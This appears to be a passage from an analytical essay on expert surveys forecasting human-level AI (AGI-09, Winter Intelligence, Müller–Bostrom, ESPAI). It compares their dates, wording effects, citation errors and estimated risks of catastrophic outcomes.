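The AGI group's median 10% date passed in 2022. A person who gives a 10% chance by 2022 thinks the machine probably won't exist by then, so the date passing doesn't make her forecast wrong. It would be evidence of poor forecasting only if her 10% forecasts almost never came true across many different questions.

Having 10% dates from dozens of people that have now passed doesn't make the forecasts easier to judge, because they were all forecasting the same event. If 40 people each say there is a 10% chance of rain tomorrow and it stays dry, none of them has been shown wrong. The three AGI-09 milestones, which all had a median 10% date of 2020, are a little more informative because they are different events, but they aren't independent, since a breakthrough in AI could easily bring all three closer.

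A missed 90% date is stronger evidence of a bad forecast than a missed 50% date. Hiroshi Yamakawa expected engineers to build HLMI between 2017 and 2025, so he was wrong under any definition of HLMI that has not yet been met. Few respondents made predictions that could have failed so soon. In the Winter Intelligence poll, nobody gave a 50% date before 2030 or a 90% date before 2050, so hardly anything that has happened since could have shown any of the 35 respondents to be badly mistaken.

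### Past predictions of AI

Few of the surveys' own forecasts have been settled, so older predictions are the next best guide to how far to trust them. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute, reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if someone had given a range and the 50% date if there was one, and used his judgement for phrases like "during this century".

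The two authors first explain why experts should be bad at predicting human-level AI. People become good at judging things when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback, but most people who predict human-level AI never do. They also distinguish grind, which is a large amount of known work, from insight. Project managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Many AGI-09 respondents thought that AGI was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. If so, their dates were forecasts of insight, and a wide range was the only sensible answer. Their median dates for a 10% and a 90% chance of AI passing the Turing test were 55 years apart.

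The authors also used the database to test two popular jokes about AI predictions. One is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. This was false, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The other is that AI is always about twenty years away. They found some support for this, reporting that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen earlier predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They saw no sign that expertise improved the predictions.

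The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. It had a column for how each prediction had been justified, in which "expert authority" was a possible entry. Exactly 62 predictions had that label, the same as the supposed number of experts. An AI researcher who gave an argument for his date was therefore counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were in both groups because they had explained some predictions but not others. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and attributed the error to a miscommunication about what the data meant. He pointed out that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had made the data public.

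Armstrong then redid the analysis with the predictors sorted by field:

| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

He calls the data "incredibly sparse", but the AGI researchers resemble the futurists much more than they resemble other people in AI, and over half of their predictions fall in the suspicious range. The correction removes the evidence that expertise made no difference to what people predicted, but it doesn't show that any group was more accurate.

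The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker than it looks. A prediction can fail only once its date has passed, so the 15 failures couldn't include a prediction made in 1970 for 2070. And if one person says "twenty years" in 1965 and another says it twenty years before the machine arrives, their predictions look identical on a chart of waiting times, although the second is right. A date's resemblance to failed predictions is a good reason to be suspicious of it, but can't show that it is wrong.

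The same goes for the point that experts often disagree by fifty years or more. Such disagreement means that most of them must be far off, but the group's middle estimate can still be reasonable, as it was with Watson.

Some respondents will find out fairly soon how their predictions turned out. About 25 of the 60 people who answered the AGI-11 survey chose "before 2030" for AGI, and the two highly cited authors who responded only after Müller and Bostrom emailed them personally gave, on average, a 90% chance of HLMI by 2030.

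## How the surveys were used and what later surveys found

Most readers learned of the four surveys from second- or third-hand accounts, often without finding out who had answered. AI Impacts has since asked far more people some of the same questions in ESPAI, its recurring survey of machine-learning researchers. The results help show which of the earlier answers depended on how the questions were worded and which depended on who answered them.

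### From conference attendees to "AI experts"

*h+ Magazine*, a transhumanist publication, published an account of the AGI-09 survey in February 2010. A Slashdot post about it by destinyland drew 979 comments. The post begins with "21 AI experts" but never mentions that all 21 had been at a conference on building AGI. It reports that seven of them expected Nobel-quality work from AI within 20 years, but not that nine thought superhuman machines would never exist. The numbers in the post are accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that AI researchers in general expected superhuman machines soon.

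One commenter objected that most AI researchers had no such grand goals, and that "a fringe few" kept making failed predictions that gave the field a bad name. The complaint would have been stronger if the commenter had known that the 21 experts were attendees of an AGI conference.

The title of James Barrat's 2013 book, *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, is much gloomier than the answers he and Goertzel had collected at AGI-11, where about 85% of respondents expected AGI to be a net positive. Barrat could report their optimism and think it mistaken without contradicting himself. When Wait But Why printed the AGI-11 dates in 2015, it told readers that they came from Goertzel's conference.

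Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a table of the median dates from the Müller–Bostrom survey. Bostrom repeats the main caveats, warning that small samples, selection biases and the unreliability of such opinions rule out strong conclusions, and he thinks the medians leave too little probability for a late arrival. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, he calls the target "human-level machine intelligence", a phrase that he and Müller had deliberately kept off their questionnaire because it is hard to pin down. He kept the definition about human professions, so a careful reader loses little, but "human-level" suggests a machine with a humanlike mind more than one that can do most jobs.

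Academic citations can also omit the caveats. Grace and colleagues list the AGI-09, Winter Intelligence and Müller–Bostrom surveys among "previous surveys of AI experts", although fewer than a quarter of the Winter Intelligence participants worked in AI. A reader who sees only this one-line citation may assume that all three surveyed the same kind of people.

### Copying errors

AI Impacts gives the TOP100 group's median dates as 2022, 2040 and 2075, but the paper by Müller and Bostrom gives 2024, 2050 and 2070. AI Impacts' dates match the combined results in the row below, so somebody presumably copied the wrong line. AI Impacts' overview of timeline surveys contains the same mistake, probably for the same reason.

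This error removes the ten-year difference between the AGI group and the highly cited authors. It is hard to notice because a combined date of 2040 looks natural when the two groups that supplied most of the responses both seem to have given that date. The page also makes a smaller error by giving the PT-AI group's response rate as 43%, when 43 people replied, or 49% of those invited.

AI Impacts' Winter Intelligence page gives 2015 as the first quartile of the dates by which participants saw a 10% chance of human-level AI. Sandberg and Bostrom's report gives 2020 as the first quartile and 2015 as the earliest answer. The error makes it look as if a quarter of the participants gave a date within four years, when it may have been only one person.

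*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, misdescribes an ESPAI question about when machines could take over all human jobs. It states that this milestone "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but the questionnaire instructs respondents to do the opposite: "Think feasibility, not adoption." The review's description therefore can't explain why respondents gave very late dates for the milestone, at least for those who followed the instruction.

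### What ESPAI kept and changed

AI Impacts reused the Müller–Bostrom outcome question almost word for word, with the same five outcomes. The main change was to the example given for "extremely bad", which went from existential catastrophe to human extinction. Respondents could still count a permanent loss of control to machines as extremely bad, since extinction is only an example.

The question about when HLMI would arrive kept the assumption that science continues without major disruption, but HLMI now meant that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition is much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, so anyone with consistent views should expect the new HLMI on the same date or later.

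The respondents were also different. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It added four more venues in 2023, and Grace and colleagues found that respondents from these held similar opinions to the rest. For the fourth round, in December 2024, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses. It published the results in September 2026. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in ESPAI, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names.

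The AI Impacts survey's greatest improvement was to assign question wordings at random. It gave half of the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the years, as the Oxford surveys had done. It gave the other half three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probabilities. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the halves must come from the wording.

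AI Impacts also combines the answers differently, by fitting a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and then averaging the curves. The group's 50% date is the year in which the average reaches 50%, which can differ from the median of the individual dates. Suppose three people give HLMI a 60%, a 50% and a 10% chance of existing by 2045. The median of their 50% dates is 2045, but their average probability for that year is 40%, so the group's 50% date is later.

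### ESPAI's dates from 2016 to 2024

Grace and colleagues give the dates for the first three rounds and Portfolio those for the fourth:

| ESPAI round | 50% date for all tasks (HLMI) | Years away | 50% date for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Portfolio has 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round, probably because of rounding.

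The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% date 11 years later than the TOP100 authors' date of 2050. They were not necessarily more sceptical, because either the 2016 survey's harder definition or the question format could explain the whole difference. In 2023, respondents who named years for given probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for set periods put it 34 years away. Müller and Bostrom used only the first format, which produces earlier dates. Averaging the curves may also have made ESPAI's dates later, if its sceptics were as extreme as the one in the example.

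These differences can't explain why the 2023 and 2024 dates are earlier than the TOP100 group's, because they would all tend to make ESPAI's dates later. Either opinion had changed or the populations differ. Some evidence supports a population effect, since ESPAI respondents who took their first degree in Asia expect HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America, and members of the TOP100 group were often American.

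Within ESPAI, though, most of the shift must be a change of opinion. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were the same as in 2016 and 2022. The date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next fourteen months, which included the release of ChatGPT.

By 2023, ESPAI respondents who answered in the Oxford format were giving a 50% date of about 2040. The AGI group had given the same date in December 2012, but the ESPAI respondents gave it for a machine that had to meet a higher standard. Mainstream researchers were therefore giving a date that had once set the AGI community apart. This doesn't show that the AGI community was right, since both groups could be wrong.

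The answers about particular tasks make the HLMI dates seem less reliable. AI Impacts asked about 18 tasks in 2016 and again later. By 2023, the predicted dates for 15 of them had moved later, although the date for HLMI, which includes every task, had moved earlier. Perhaps some of these tasks had turned out to be harder than expected while others progressed quickly. But respondents may also have based their HLMI dates more on a general impression of how fast AI is moving than on a calculation from the individual tasks.

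Other recent experts are less optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a panel surveyed in spring 2026. The median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median probability that it arrives before 2100 was 80%, so an expert who held both median views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050. The panel's definition of AGI was easier to meet than ESPAI's in that it covered only mainly non-physical occupations, though the machine had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in each.

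### Tasks and occupations

The gap between ESPAI's two dates for full automation is much larger than any difference between the groups surveyed in 2012–2013. In 2023, one set of participants gave a 50% chance of all tasks being automatable by 2047, while another set gave the same chance for all occupations by 2116. The definitions are almost parallel, since both concern when machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people, regardless of whether anyone would use them.

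The occupations date was 69 years later than the tasks date in the 2023 survey and 56 years later in the 2024 survey, though the two should be close together. An accountant's job consists of tasks such as checking invoices, explaining a tax bill and calming an angry client, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do the whole job. The gap is mostly in the later part of the forecast, since the 10% dates in 2023 were only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037.

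Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they point to two differences between the questionnaires. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science continues undisturbed. The occupations group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". The examples seem a more likely cause than the missing assumption, because respondents would have to expect a great deal of disruption to add 69 years.

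*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combines the answers to both questions, giving a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is sensible because the two questions are nearly the same, although the average depends on how much weight each version gets.

Müller and Bostrom asked about "most human professions", which sounds more like the occupations question. If they had first asked respondents to think of the hardest profession, their headline date of 2040 might have been decades later. The wording wouldn't explain the difference between the AGI and TOP100 groups, because both received the same questionnaire.

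### The chance of an extremely bad outcome

The median ESPAI respondent gave an extremely bad outcome from HLMI a 5% chance in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In a separate 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, which used the same five outcomes, the median was 2%. Müller and Bostrom published only averages, so their results should be compared with ESPAI's averages, which were 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. The 2023 figure is close to the TOP100 group's 8% and far below the AGI group's 24%. Since the wording hardly changed, the difference from the AGI group is probably due to who was surveyed.

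ESPAI respondents also resembled the TOP100 group on superintelligence. Their median probability that machines would become vastly better than humans within thirty years of HLMI was 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022 and 2023, compared with 50% for the TOP100 group and 90% for the AGI group. ESPAI's definition of HLMI already requires machines to outperform people at every task, so the remaining step should be shorter, which makes it more striking that its respondents gave lower figures than the AGI group. Mainstream researchers moved much more towards the AGI community's dates for HLMI than towards its view of what would happen next.

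ESPAI's results also allow a rough estimate of the AGI group's unpublished median. ESPAI's average was nearly three times its median in 2022 and nearly twice its median in 2023. If the AGI group's answers were equally skewed, its average probability of 24% for existential catastrophe corresponds to a median of about 9% to 13%.

ESPAI also supports Sandberg and Bostrom's finding that many individuals took both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes seriously. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both, and 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of that 68% still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

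AI Impacts also asks respondents directly about extinction. In one version of the question, they estimate how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the average answer was 16.2%, compared with 9% for an extremely bad outcome in the five-outcome question. Unlike that question, the direct one doesn't assume that HLMI will exist, so its answers should be lower if anything. People may think harder about a disaster when it has its own question than when it is the last of five options.

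The fourth round's most quoted results come from the direct question, for which Portfolio reports an average of 18.3% and a median of 10%, up from a median of 5% in 2023. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small rise in the share giving at least 10%, from just under half to just over half, was enough to double the median. That share was 47% in 2023 among those who saw this version, and 51% in 2024 for the three versions of the question combined. The average of 18.3% matches the pooled 18% for existential catastrophe in the Müller–Bostrom survey, but the questions are too different for this to show that opinion stayed the same.

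Newspaper coverage included more of the caveats than Slashdot's had in 2010. Portfolio explains that the sample doesn't represent the whole AI industry, and SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* mentions that only about a tenth of the people approached replied.

Nobody appears to have polled an AGI conference on the five outcomes since 2012, but a recent survey at Harvard shows how much results can depend on the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at an event on the subject answered an adapted version of ESPAI's extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the average was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% in ESPAI. Unlike ESPAI, the Harvard survey offered bands and added the word "unimpeded", and it followed more than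 two further years of AI progress. Even so, much of the gap between the medians probably comes from who chose to attend.
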